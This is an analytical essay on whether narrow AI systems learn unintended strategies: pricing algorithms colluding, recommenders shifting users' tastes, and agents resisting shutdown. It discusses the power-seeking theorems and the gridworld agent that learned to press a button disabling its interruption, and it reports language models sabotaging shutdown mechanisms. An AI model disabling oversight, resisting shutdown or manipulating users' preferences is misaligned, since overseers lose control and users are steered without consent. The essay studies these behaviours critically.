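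A unit costs each seller 1 to supply. At the competitive price, about 1.47, neither seller could earn more in a single period by changing its price alone. The monopoly price, which gives the highest combined profit, is about 1.93. Under the simulation's demand formula, each seller earns 0.22 per period if both charge the competitive price and 0.34 if both charge the monopoly price. But if one seller cuts its price from the monopoly level to 1.65, it earns 0.41 and the other earns 0.19. Undercutting raises a seller's profit immediately, so we would expect high prices to collapse unless something prevents it.

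The sellers use Q-learning, a model-free method that stores its estimates in a table. Each seller can choose from 15 prices and remembers what both charged in the previous period. There are therefore 225 possible situations and 3,375 entries in the table, each estimating the present and future profit from charging a particular price in a particular situation. After every period, the algorithm updates the entry it has just used:

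new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × highest estimate in the next situation)

The learning rate α is 0.15 in the main experiment, and the discount δ is 0.95. Suppose the old estimate is 5, the seller earns 0.30, and the highest estimate in the next situation is 5.5. The new estimate is 0.85 × 5 + 0.15 × (0.30 + 0.95 × 5.5), or about 5.08.

The sellers begin by choosing prices at random. They do so less and less often, and otherwise choose the price with the highest estimate. In the main experiment, they still choose at random 67% of the time after 100,000 periods, but only 2% after a million. They cannot communicate, have no information about demand beyond their own results, and are not instructed to cooperate.

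Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 pairs, normally until neither seller's preferred price in any situation had changed for 100,000 periods. They then measured how much of the possible gain over competition the sellers had made:

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The profit gain averaged 85%. It stayed between 70% and 90% across a wide range of learning and exploration settings, but fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

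High prices could simply mean that the algorithms had learned badly. To check this, the researchers tried conditions in which retaliation cannot support high prices. When they reduced δ to 0.35, so that future profit counted for little, the profit gain fell to 16%. It was also small when the sellers could not remember past prices and so could not respond to a price cut.

The researchers then took trained pairs and forced one seller to undercut the other for a single period. In response, the other seller cut its own price, for example from 1.78 to about 1.54. Both prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven periods. The lower profits during this price war made undercutting unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

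Calvano and colleagues concluded that the algorithms had learned to collude. In economics, collusion requires a scheme that rewards sellers for keeping prices high and punishes those that undercut, so high prices alone are not enough. As further evidence of punishment, the researchers pointed out that after a small forced cut, both sellers went on to charge even less than the forced price. They argued that a system merely drifting back to its resting point would not do this.

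### Slow learning and simple markets

The sellers learn very slowly. With average settings, a pair took about 850,000 periods to settle, which is eight years if they change prices every five minutes. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) estimates that learning would take dozens of years in real time. It adds that a seller cannot learn to collude while its rival chooses prices at random, because such a rival never punishes undercutting.

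Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise long before the sellers' strategies stabilise, and that firms could train their algorithms in simulation first. But simulated training helps less here than in Go because sellers have to coordinate with a particular rival. When the researchers paired trained sellers with new rivals and let them keep learning, the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%. It then recovered to somewhat below its old level in less than a tenth of the original training time.

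The simulated market is also much simpler than a real one. When one seller entered and left at random, the profit gain fell below 60% and undercutting was often profitable. The choice of algorithm matters too. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) finds no evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices, and cites research on a simple game in which certain deterministic algorithms always learned to cooperate while randomised ones never did. These are good reasons not to predict shop prices from the simulation, but they don't settle what the simulated sellers had learned.

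### Strategy or failed learning

*Learning to Charge More* (2025) distinguishes genuine collusion, in which punishment sustains high prices, from spurious collusion, in which the algorithms have failed to discover profitable undercutting. It cites Abada and Lambin, who attribute the high prices to imperfect exploration. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) similarly suggests that algorithms may simply have learned to return to their usual price after a shock.

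The most thorough test so far is Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026). They trained 1,024 pairs in the same simulated market, switched off learning and repeated the undercutting experiment. They largely replicated the original result. The rival cut its price in 1,013 pairs, prices returned to their old pattern in 1,006, and undercutting for one period lost money in 92%.

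They then forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level instead. In 960 pairs, the rival cut its price, just as it had when undercut. Cutting prices in response to an increase is an odd way to protect high prices, but it could still be punishment, because a crude rule could punish any change.

Because the policies are tables, the researchers could trace what each pair would do from each of the 225 situations. In 914 pairs, every situation eventually led to the same prices or the same repeating cycle of prices, so such a pair will return to its usual prices after any disturbance. This also weakens the argument from small price cuts, since the tables can lead a pair through very low prices on the way back, whatever the disturbance was. Training still made a difference, as trained pairs returned 99% of the time and took five periods, while pairs with random tables returned 70% of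 the time and took about 14.

Punishment should also make undercutting unprofitable in general, not just for one period. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the best possible plan against each seller's fixed policy and found that it would raise the other seller's profit by 17.5% on average. Both sellers were already doing as well as they could in only one pair. This appears to contradict Calvano and colleagues, who found that neither seller could do better against the other in about half of their main sessions. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier check covered only single changes of price, whereas theirs allows a seller to move away from the usual prices permanently. Differences in training explain some of the gap, since the average gain fell to 10.4% in five pairs whose training was closer to that used by Calvano and colleagues.

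The evidence now favours failed learning as the main explanation, with a limited role for retaliation. A brief undercut does lose money because of how the rival responds. But more profitable plans exist, and the sellers never found them because they stopped experimenting.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also paired sellers that had never faced each other, with learning still off. They measured prices on a scale where 0 is competitive and 1 is monopoly. The average fell from 0.669 for the original pairs to 0.134 for the new ones, and it fell just as far when the new partners had previously settled on the same price. A seller could have the goal of keeping prices high and still be unable to coordinate with an unfamiliar partner. However, the researchers also tested each seller against an opponent that charged a high price until it was undercut, then switched permanently to the competitive price.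 The seller only had to avoid undercutting this opponent to keep its price high, but 77% of the sellers undercut it within four periods.

High prices are therefore a product of a market in which two algorithms have adapted to each other, and they do not seem to be a goal of either seller.

### Petrol stations and traders

The best field evidence comes from Germany, where pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) found that stations that adopted the software increased their margins, but only if they had local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it.

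The researchers had no list of which stations used the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in pricing, as two of them explain in a summary of the study (Clark and Ershov, 2023). They looked at how often a station changed its prices, how fast it responded to rivals, and how it reacted to changes in the oil price and the local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these patterns shifted within four weeks, and about 20% of stations met that test.

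Stations that buy the software may also have better managers, who could raise margins without it. To allow for this, the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software to predict whether each station would adopt it. A brand's decision affects its stations' chances of adopting but should not depend on the manager of any one station. On this basis, adoption raised margins by about 15%. In small markets where every station adopted, margins were almost 40% higher than in those where none did.

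The pattern suggests that the software weakened competition. If it had raised margins only by predicting demand better, stations with no local rivals should have benefited too. In a 2020 draft of the study, Assad and colleagues also report that margins began to rise only about a year after all the stations in a market had adopted the software, as we would expect if the algorithms had to learn. Stations in these markets also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to respond to a price rise. This is closer to punishing undercutting than what the simulated sellers did, since they reacted to both cuts and rises.

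Still, nobody outside the companies knows what the software does. A programmer could have written a rule to match every price cut, in which case the algorithm did not learn the response. Clark and Ershov also suggest that competing stations may buy the same program, which coordinates their prices using data from all of them. The year's delay could also reflect managers gradually giving the software more control. The study is fairly strong evidence that algorithms raised prices, but much weaker evidence of how they did so. Since margins rose in small markets only when every station adopted the software, the increase seems to come from the market as a whole rather than from any one program.

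This may also be happening in businesses other than petrol stations. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites a study of Amazon that found patterns consistent with sellers coordinating without an agreement. This poses a legal difficulty because competition law mostly targets agreements, and these algorithms may not make any.

Algorithms in financial markets could learn faster because they trade so often. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) studied simulated traders that have private information about an asset's value. A trader who buys heavily on this information pushes up the price, which reveals the information to others. The traders can therefore all earn more if each trades less aggressively, although any one of them may be tempted to trade more.

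Dou and colleagues first worked out when traders could, in theory, keep refraining from aggressive trading, then replaced the traders with reinforcement learning algorithms. The algorithms made profits above the competitive level without agreement, communication or intent. Fair Observer, an online magazine, summarises the two mechanisms. In one, the algorithms learn to use a price movement as the trigger for punishing trading that departs from the usual pattern. In the other, they share learning biases. For example, they might all give up aggressive trading after a few unlucky losses and never find out that it would have been profitable.

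Aaron Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion", which normally means a secret agreement. Economists, including Calvano and colleagues, use it more broadly, so the first mechanism can qualify without an agreement. The second does not fit even this broader definition, because it involves no punishment. It is also not a strategy in any useful sense, because the extra profit is a side effect of several algorithms making the same mistake. In the first mechanism, by contrast, each trader's restraint depends on how the others would respond. These results come from simulations and do not show that trading firms' algorithms behave this way.

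### Changing the user

A recommender's choices can change its users' tastes. Suppose a user clicks on half of the cookery videos that an app recommends and 30% of the political ones, but after ten days of daily political videos would click on 80% of them. If the app recommends one video a day, cookery gets 15 clicks in 30 days, while politics gets 3 in the first ten days and 16 in the next twenty, for a total of 19. A recommender trained to get the next click will recommend cookery, but one trained to maximise clicks over the month can get more by recommending politics, even though nobody specified changing the user's tastes as an aim.

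Whether training leads a system to this option depends on whether the later effects can influence the training. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that a small change to the training method can determine the outcome. In one of the paper's tests, an agent repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting adds half a point to its reward in the current round but subtracts a full point in the next. The researchers set the agent to learn only from its current reward, so it should always defect, and with ordinary training it almost always learned to.

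They then added population-based training, which trains many agents at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The agents now often learned to cooperate. An agent that cooperated in the previous round scores higher in the present one, so the procedure is more likely to copy it, even though the agent learns nothing from the future benefit. Without population-based training, a Q-learning agent that ignored future reward also kept cooperating in three of five runs, because its recent choices were correlated with its present reward.

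Krueger and colleagues next simulated a news site where seeing an article on a topic always increases a user's interest in it, and users who don't like the top article visit less often. A small network chooses the top article and learns to predict what users will click. With population-based training, the network became accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further, and the mix of people using the site changed faster. Above 60% accuracy, networks trained this way caused more change than equally accurate networks trained without it.

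The simulation shows that a developer can reward a system only for predicting clicks and still end up selecting systems that make users easier to predict. The researchers tried to prevent this by moving the agents between copies of the environment, so that no agent benefited from its own earlier actions. This worked well in the simple tests but not on the news site. The simulation guaranteed that users would change, so it isn't evidence about how easily real people's interests shift.

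Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, compared a recommender that learned to maximise immediate engagement with one that learned to maximise total engagement over ten steps. Their simulated users gradually come to prefer the kind of content they expect to see. Some preferences also make users' choices more predictable, which makes those users easier to keep engaged.

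The researchers scored the items users chose against three sets of preferences: those the users held at the time, those they started with, and those they would have developed under random recommendations. They also trained a third recommender whose reward included all three scores.

| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Original preferences | Preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
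| Short-term | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with all three scores in its reward | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender achieved the most engagement by moving users towards a narrow set of preferences. Their eventual choices had about zero value by their original preferences. The short-term recommender moved users in the same direction, but less far. Including the other two scores in the reward largely prevented the shift but reduced engagement by about 30%.

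Changing users' preferences is a side effect for the short-term recommender, because its training takes no account of what they will like later. For the long-term recommender, it is a strategy for getting more engagement later. That does not make changed preferences a goal in themselves, and nobody looked inside the trained system for a representation of them. Carroll and colleagues also designed the simulation so that a long-term recommender would benefit from changing users' preferences, and they warn that not every real setting will be like this.

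### What real platforms have shown

Many commercial recommenders are closer to the short-term kind. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) reports that companies commonly rank items by how likely a user is to engage with them briefly. This gives a recommender little direct incentive to change its users, although Krueger and colleagues' results suggest that the wider training process might still favour versions that change them.

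Some platforms now reward longer-term results. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a system that Pinterest uses in several parts of its service. The system's rewards cover deeper engagement within a session, signs of negative engagement, and whether people start using Pinterest for things beyond their established interests. In experiments on real users, these rewards improved engagement and retention.

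At least one large platform therefore has a milder form of the incentive in the simulations. But a user who takes up gardening after seeing pictures of gardens may have developed a new interest or had it all along. Higher engagement and retention are consistent with both, so they do not show that the recommender changed what people like.

A recommender can produce a lasting result that nobody chose. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment on a platform's campaign to promote social good. The campaign unexpectedly made the platform more engaging. The recommender learned from what people did during the campaign and changed the mix of content in their feeds, and the effect on engagement continued after the campaign ended.

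The lasting change was a side effect of a system that kept learning from its users while they responded to what it showed them. The study does not show that the recommender was steering towards that change, and its suggestion that campaigns can reveal "latent preferences" implies that some users may already have had these tastes. To test whether a recommender discovers tastes or changes them, a platform could randomly assign people to a short-term or a long-term recommender for several months, then give both groups the same random selection of items and compare their choices.

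## Self-preservation and other drives

A drive is a tendency that would appear whatever a system's job was. A chess program and a pricing algorithm that had drives would both tend to stay switched on, gather resources or seek control. By contrast, a recommender that changes its users' tastes to get more clicks next month is still doing its job, although in a way nobody intended. Researchers have argued since 2008 about whether having a goal leads to drives, and their standard example is a narrow system. Pauketat and colleagues analysed a 2023 poll of US adults in which people who thought that language models set their own goals also tended to think that the models sought power.

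### The chess robot

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The basic AI drives* (2008) that an AI system with a harmless goal can be dangerous unless people design it carefully. In a talk the same year, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he described a chess robot that resists being turned off, breaks into other machines to copy itself and steals resources. It resists being turned off because it can't play chess while it is off, so a shutdown would be very bad for its goal.

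The other drives follow the same pattern. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro reasons that more resources would help the robot play better, copies of it would play more games, and changing its goal would lead to less chess. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that the robot would resist learning to care about checkers. Omohundro allows for exceptions, such as a system whose goal is to turn itself off, but thinks they are irrelevant to most real systems.

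His conclusion about the off-switch depends on five premises:

1. The robot has a goal, playing good chess, that extends beyond the present game.
2. If someone turns it off, it will play less chess.
3. It can do something that makes this less likely.
4. It represents its off-switch, or can at least predict that certain events would stop it from playing.
5. It chooses actions by their predicted effects on its goal.

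The fourth premise is easy to miss because any person would know what an off-switch does. Omohundro comes close to stating it in the talk, where he assumes that the system has some ability to model the future effects of its actions. But a system can be very good at predicting the effects of some actions and unable to predict the effects of others. AlphaZero's search follows thousands of lines of play, but these contain only board positions, so none includes the system being switched off.

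A chess program also fails the first and third premises. Its search compares ways of finishing the present game, so it loses nothing by its own measure if someone turns it off afterwards, and it can only choose moves. Omohundro was mainly discussing much more powerful systems, which could examine and rewrite their own software, so his argument does not imply that today's chess programs will resist being turned off. But he goes too far in applying the drives to "any system which is trying to accomplish something", including bacteria, because many systems that steer towards an outcome do not meet all five conditions.

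*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*, a blog post from the university research project Responsible Intelligent Systems, goes further and argues that a chess program cannot have such drives even in principle. The program's goal has meaning only within the set of possibilities its programmers gave it to search, so more computing power would only make it better at searching chess positions. The post accepts that the answer would change if those possibilities included actions outside the game, as they might if someone taught chess to a military drone. This is a good reply to the idea that a chess program would become dangerous just by getting better at chess, but it leaves open what happens when a narrow system can detect and affect its off-switch.

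### Evolution and the coffee robot

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), the neuroscientist Tony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun give a different reason for doubting that AI has drives. They argue that animals evolved a survival instinct through natural selection, and that AI systems, which did not go through it, had no need to develop one, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. Zador and LeCun add that intelligence and dominance do not always go together in nature. Orangutans are among the most intelligent animals, but they live largely alone, and the females do not seek dominance.

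Alex Turner points out the gap in this argument in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*. The fact that evolution can produce a survival instinct does not mean that nothing else can. Aeroplanes, for example, can fly even though they did not evolve as birds did. Zador and LeCun do show that we cannot expect a machine to protect itself just because animals do, so we need some other reason to expect it.

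*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves an online exchange in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human may switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The best plan for fetching coffee includes pressing the button, even if the risk of being switched off is tiny and the robot's reward does not include survival. Instrumental convergence is the general claim that survival and resources are useful for almost any goal.

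Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and there is a 1% chance that the human will switch the robot off first. The robot's expected reward is 0.99 if it doesn't press the button and 1 if it does. If pressing the button lowered its reward by more than 0.01, perhaps by delaying the coffee, the robot would do better to accept the risk. Zador similarly objected that attacking humans would usually be a poor plan because they might retaliate. Russell replied that pressing the button is optimal in the case he had defined. He is right, and this one case shows that a reason for self-protection need not come from evolution, but it doesn't show how often real tasks are like this.

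Two of LeCun's replies apply particularly well to narrow systems. He argues that the robot no longer has a reason to survive once it has delivered the coffee, and that current systems are trained in advance and then carry out the task "with no regards to the objective". The grid agent, for example, kept walking to its corner after its developer deleted the reward. Such a system will not work out after training that it ought to survive, but training could already have taught it to press the button if the button was there and pressing it led to more reward.

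The forum post *Fetch The Coffee!* explains that Russell's example also brings two very different machines to mind. One is a sort of robot vacuum cleaner with a cup holder, for which the button that disables the human is just "Button A". The other is a servant that understands English and could fetch cakes just as well. Only the second could realise in an unfamiliar situation that someone was about to switch it off. The post suggests that a machine with that much understanding might also recognise that hurting people is not part of fetching coffee. Either way, the narrow robot could learn to press Button A without understanding what it does.

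Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, explicitly applies the argument to agents that can create subgoals. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), he says that any sufficiently intelligent agent with this ability will realise that it has to survive to achieve the goals people gave it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell replies that people do not behave this way when asked to get coffee, and that nobody expects the video generator Sora to worry about being shut off halfway through a video. Hinton could accept the second example, since Sora may not create subgoals of the relevant kind. A chess network that represents a later move in order to choose the present one arguably creates subgoals, but they concern squares and pieces.

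### Boudry's defence of the sceptics

In *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* (Human Progress, 2026), the philosopher Maarten Boudry defends a position close to Zador and LeCun's. He accepts that a chess program has a goal in a loose sense, but says this goal applies to only one game or even one move, whereas animals' goals persist from one situation to the next. He points out that no chess engine resists being switched off just before it delivers checkmate. He thinks developers should give more advanced systems goals that apply only while the systems are running and remain subject to further instructions.

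The chess engine is a weak test of this view because it has no way to resist. Boudry gives a better example in his replies to readers of Human Progress. A drone instructed to find a target and blow itself up can move and act in the world, yet it has no instinct to preserve itself. One reader objected that the drone has to preserve itself until it reaches the target. Both points are reasonable. The drone might dodge gunfire on the way and then destroy itself, because it would protect itself only as long as doing so served its task.

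Boudry concedes that blind natural selection could give AI a real drive to survive. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), he notes that selection works in software as it does in living things. *The Selfish Machine?*, which he wrote with Simon Friederich, responds to the argument that AI systems are already undergoing natural selection. Boudry compares the present situation to the breeding of domestic animals, because people decide which systems to copy and generally choose obedient ones.

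Narrow systems do undergo selection of this kind. Population-based training is one example, and a company may also test several versions of a recommender and keep the one that holds users' attention longest. A version that makes users dependent on it could therefore stay in service for years without representing its own survival or acting to prevent its replacement. This could keep a harmful system running, but it would result from the company's choices and would not be evidence of a drive in the recommender.

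Boudry's claim that language models are also indifferent to being shut down is harder to defend. A reader cited a study by Palisade Research in which several of thirteen language models sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task. Boudry replied that this behaviour varies with the wording of the instructions and looks more like role-play than a stable drive. The models in the study, like those in the break-ins of 2026, are general-purpose, so their behaviour cannot settle the question for narrow systems.

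### Why AlphaZero's desires stay on the board

Jebari and Lundborg, in *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, explain in more detail why a narrow system's goal might never lead to a drive. They say an agent desires something if it is disposed to do whatever it believes will bring that thing about. This does not require feelings, and they would ascribe desires even to a thermostat. They call a desire "productive" if it can direct behaviour in many different situations. A rabbit's desire to satisfy its hunger is productive because, once the rabbit believes there is salad nearby, it also wants to eat the salad.

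AlphaZero plays chess better than any human, but Jebari and Lundborg think its desire to get the pieces on a digital board into a winning position is very unproductive. AlphaZero can derive only narrower desires from it, such as the desire to move a pawn from d2 to d3. If it wanted to win chess matches in general, and knew enough about the world, it would try to persuade people to play against it.

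They argue that this limit is permanent unless something outside the system changes it. An agent can get new beliefs from the world, which confirms or contradicts them, but it can derive new desires only from those it already has, and an unproductive desire cannot lead to a more productive one. AlphaZero could therefore become much better at chess without acquiring a desire to make paper clips or to stay switched on.

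Jebari and Lundborg consider an objection based on a game described by the physicist Max Tegmark. A computer controls a character that earns points for saving sheep, and a wolf can kill the character. Tegmark says the computer learns to want to survive, because a dead character saves no sheep. They reply that the computer has only learned which sequence of moves gets the highest score, and would not avoid other digital predators in the maze.

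Their reply is too hasty, because whether the computer would avoid a new predator depends on its training. A computer trained in a single maze might well have learned a fixed sequence of moves. But Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agent dodged obstacles in levels it had never seen, so it could not have been relying on a memorised sequence. An agent trained with many kinds of predator would probably avoid some unfamiliar ones too. It would still be trying to survive only within the game, as a chess network protects its king, and would have no reason to protect the hardware it runs on.

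Jebari and Lundborg also assume that a system's desires match its instructions, but goal misgeneralisation shows that this is not always true. An unintended aim is not necessarily broader than the intended one, though. In CoinRun, running right is as confined to the game as seeking the coin. Their argument is therefore fairly convincing about AlphaZero, whose world contains no off-switch. It is less reassuring about a narrow system whose world does contain one, because even a very unproductive desire, such as reaching a particular square, would be enough to make disabling the switch worthwhile.

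### The power-seeking theorem

Russell's coffee robot is a single case. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) covers all possible goals, representing each as a reward function, a rule that gives a value to every state the agent can be in. It proves that in many environments, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open, which usually includes avoiding shutdown.

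Suppose an agent can switch itself off now, or stay on and then choose among three lasting outcomes. The agent cares about the long run. If we draw the values of the four possibilities independently from the same distribution, and no two are equal, each is equally likely to be the highest. Switching off is therefore best a quarter of the time, and staying on is better the other three-quarters, although nothing in the example makes being off especially bad. With 99 outcomes instead of three, switching off would be best only 1% of the time.

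When Turner and colleagues say that "most" reward functions favour staying on, they mean most of the rearrangements of any given set of values, so the theorem does not depend on random draws. Any four different values, such as 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2, can be assigned to the four possibilities in 24 ways. The highest value falls on "off" in six of them and on A, B or C in the other 18.

They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it by how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many reward functions:

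power of a state = average of [(1 − γ)/γ × (best total reward from that state onwards − reward in the state itself)]

Here γ is the discount factor, and the fraction (1 − γ)/γ converts a total into an average per step. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a switched-off agent has a power of 1/2, because it has only one possible future, whose average value is 1/2. An agent that can still choose among A, B and C has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three such values.

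Turner and colleagues apply the result to Pac-Man. When a ghost catches the player, the game enters a "game over" state that it can never leave, whereas a living player can still reach thousands of other lasting outcomes. For most reward functions, the best long-run policy therefore avoids immediate death, even though most of those functions have nothing to do with the game's score.

The agent also has to give weight to later outcomes. An agent that considered only the next step would ignore the three outcomes beyond the state it enters by staying on. It would compare only that state with being off, and each would be better half the time.

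### Why the theorem does not describe a trained agent

The figure of a quarter is a share of possible goals, not the probability that a particular agent will switch itself off. For example, if the reward gives 0.9 to being off and 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2 to the other outcomes, an optimal agent always switches off. Developers train a narrow system on one reward, chosen for a purpose, so a count of all the rewards they might have chosen is weak evidence of what that system will do. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward and that some rearrangements are more likely than others.

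The theorem also covers only optimal policies, which trained systems rarely have. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) show that a similar result holds for many imperfect ways of making decisions, as long as they are "retargetable". This roughly means that moving the high values to different outcomes would change what the agent chooses.

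A harder problem is that a trained agent may not pursue its reward at all, as Turner himself later argued. For example, a theorem about the CoinRun agent's reward would not have predicted that the agent would run past the coin.

The evidence for other drives is weaker still. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at others' expense, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) observes that they give no extended argument for this. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) accepts that power is useful for many goals but finds that this often does little to predict what an agent will do, because many of its options cannot be ranked by how much power they give. Such predictions are more useful when an agent has a chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, and a pricing algorithm that can only change fares has no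 such chance.

Some narrow agents gather things they do not need. Keys had been scarce and valuable throughout the training of the maze agent that collected useless keys, so its behaviour does not show a drive for resources. To show such a drive, an agent would have to gather useful things in tasks where it had not learned to do so.

### Goals that training leaves open

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to connect the theorem to training. They assume that an agent learns a goal, which may differ from the reward, and consider every goal that would make its behaviour in training optimal. In CoinRun, these include reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level. Training cannot distinguish between such goals because they lead to the same behaviour in every situation it includes.

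They then put the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or continue. None of the states it can reach occurred in training, so training did not constrain the values its goal assigns to them. If a goal makes shutting down best, swapping the value of shutdown with the value of one of the other states gives another goal that fits the training equally well. If the agent can return to that other state repeatedly but collects the value of shutdown only once, continuing is better under the new goal.

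With *n* such states, there are *n* possible swaps, and each gives a different goal. For every goal that favours shutdown, there are therefore at least *n* that favour avoiding it, so their share is at least *n*/(*n* + 1). With three states, this is three-quarters, as in the example with A, B and C. This time the calculation covers only goals compatible with one fixed training reward, so it addresses part of the objection that developers do not choose rewards at random.

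Krakovna and Kramar's conclusion that the agent will probably avoid shutdown also assumes that training picks one of the compatible goals uniformly at random. They list this as a simplification, and the evidence from small agents goes against it. Brown and Young could predict which objects their maze agents would prefer in new situations from the colours and shapes that had earned a reward, so those preferences were far from random. An agent that likes red things might press a red off-switch and ignore a green one.

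The assumption that the agent has learned a goal is also in doubt for many narrow systems. If the CoinRun agent only has a habit of moving right, it has no values for unfamiliar states, and it would run into an off-switch on its path just as it ran through the permeable wall. A chess network never encounters the new situation in the proof, because even in a strange position its input is a chessboard and its output is a move. The result is more relevant to a system such as a household robot, which can encounter surroundings its developers did not foresee and has many ways to act on them.

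### The off-switch in the grid

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues at DeepMind (2017) tested a small agent that did have an off-switch in its world, a grid representing a warehouse. The agent has to walk through a narrow corridor to a goal square. One tile in the corridor has a 50% chance of interrupting the agent, which then stays there until the attempt ends. A button elsewhere in the grid disables the interruption, but stepping on it requires a longer route. The researchers wanted an agent that would neither seek nor avoid interruption, so it should leave the button alone.

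The agent loses 1 point per step and gains 50 for reaching the goal. Each attempt lasts at most 100 steps. According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reused the grid, the direct route takes 8 steps and the route over the button takes 12.

| Route | If not interrupted | If interrupted | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 42 | −100 | −29 |
| Over the button | 38 | Cannot happen | 38 |

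Pressing the button therefore earns the agent 67 more points on average, although it scores four points lower whenever it would have got through anyway. The reward has no term for the button or the agent's survival.

Leike and colleagues trained two kinds of agent on the same grid with the same reward, each with a small network and for a million steps. One used A2C, a policy-gradient method like those behind the CoinRun and maze agents, and learned to step on the button, which disabled the interruption. The other used Rainbow, an improved form of the Q-learning that set prices in the simulated market, and it ignored the button and took the direct route.

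The two methods learn different things from an interruption. Suppose the goal is five moves to the left of the interruption tile, so an agent that gets through earns 45 points from there. A2C learns from the rewards that actually followed the agent's choices. About half of the agent's visits to the tile earn 45 points and the rest lose nearly 100, so A2C assigns the tile a low value. It assigns a much higher value to a route that removes the danger, even though that route is longer.

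Rainbow instead values a tile by the best move available there. During an interruption, the environment replaces the agent's chosen move, "left", with "up", which keeps it where it is. Rainbow learns that going up at this tile wastes a step and is worth 44. Its estimate for going left remains 45, because whenever it actually goes left, it gets closer to the goal. The tile's value stays at 45 however often the interruption happens, so the detour over the button looks like a waste of four steps.

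This difference agrees with a theoretical prediction by Orseau and Armstrong, but it depends on a detail of the program. Leike and colleagues had to modify Rainbow slightly so that it learned from the move the agent actually made. If Rainbow had recorded "left", the move the agent had chosen, it would have learned that going left often fails, and the tile would have lost much of its value.

The A2C result is direct evidence against the claim that a machine needs evolution, or even much intelligence, to act against its off-switch. It also shows that this behaviour can arise without the fourth premise of Omohundro's argument. The agent did not have to represent the button as an off-switch or predict what an interruption would do, because it had been interrupted hundreds of times and training had strengthened whatever behaviour avoided interruption. A system without such experience would have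 to work out that someone might switch it off.

Whether a trained agent resists interruption depends on how it learns as well as on what it is rewarded for. Both agents trained on a task in which disabling the interruption greatly increased the reward, but Rainbow did not learn to do it and the other agent did. Rainbow's result counts against the view that any goal gives a system a reason to survive and that the system will therefore protect itself.

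The A2C agent's behaviour is weak evidence of a drive, because the agent learned to step on one button in one grid and may only have a habit of walking that way. Another experiment in the same paper suggests that such habits can be fragile. Leike and colleagues trained both kinds of agent to cross a bridge over lava and then moved the bridge by one square. The agents behaved erratically, sometimes running straight into the lava, and their average scores fell to −78.5 for A2C and −72.5 for Rainbow. The A2C agent might well also fail to find the button if it were moved.

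The researchers could learn more by changing the off-switch grid experiment in two ways. First, they could remove the interruption tile after training. An agent that presses the button to avoid interruption should then stop making the detour, while an agent acting out of habit would continue. For a fair test, the agent would need some practice in grids without the tile. Second, they could train an agent to disable switches in many grids and then give it a new task with a new kind of switch. If it looked for a way to disable that one too, we would have much better evidence of a drive.

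Later studies have put language models in these grids instead. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* tests whether agents can work out safe behaviour from experience when nobody tells them what is dangerous. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives language models only a text version of the grid, their identity in it and the available actions. These models may have been trained on text about off-switches and machines that resist being switched off, so their behaviour cannot show what a small agent would learn from the grid alone.

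*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes a related theoretical problem, studied by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, in which an agent can press its own shutdown button, leave it alone or prevent anyone from pressing it. Under six assumptions, an agent that expects to achieve more by staying on will prevent shutdown, and one that expects to achieve more by being off will cause it. One assumption is that the agent plans by reasoning backwards from the final outcomes to its present choice. Rainbow left the button alone without reasoning this way, because the way it learned had kept the loss from interruption out of its estimates.

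## How laws and policy proposals treat narrow systems

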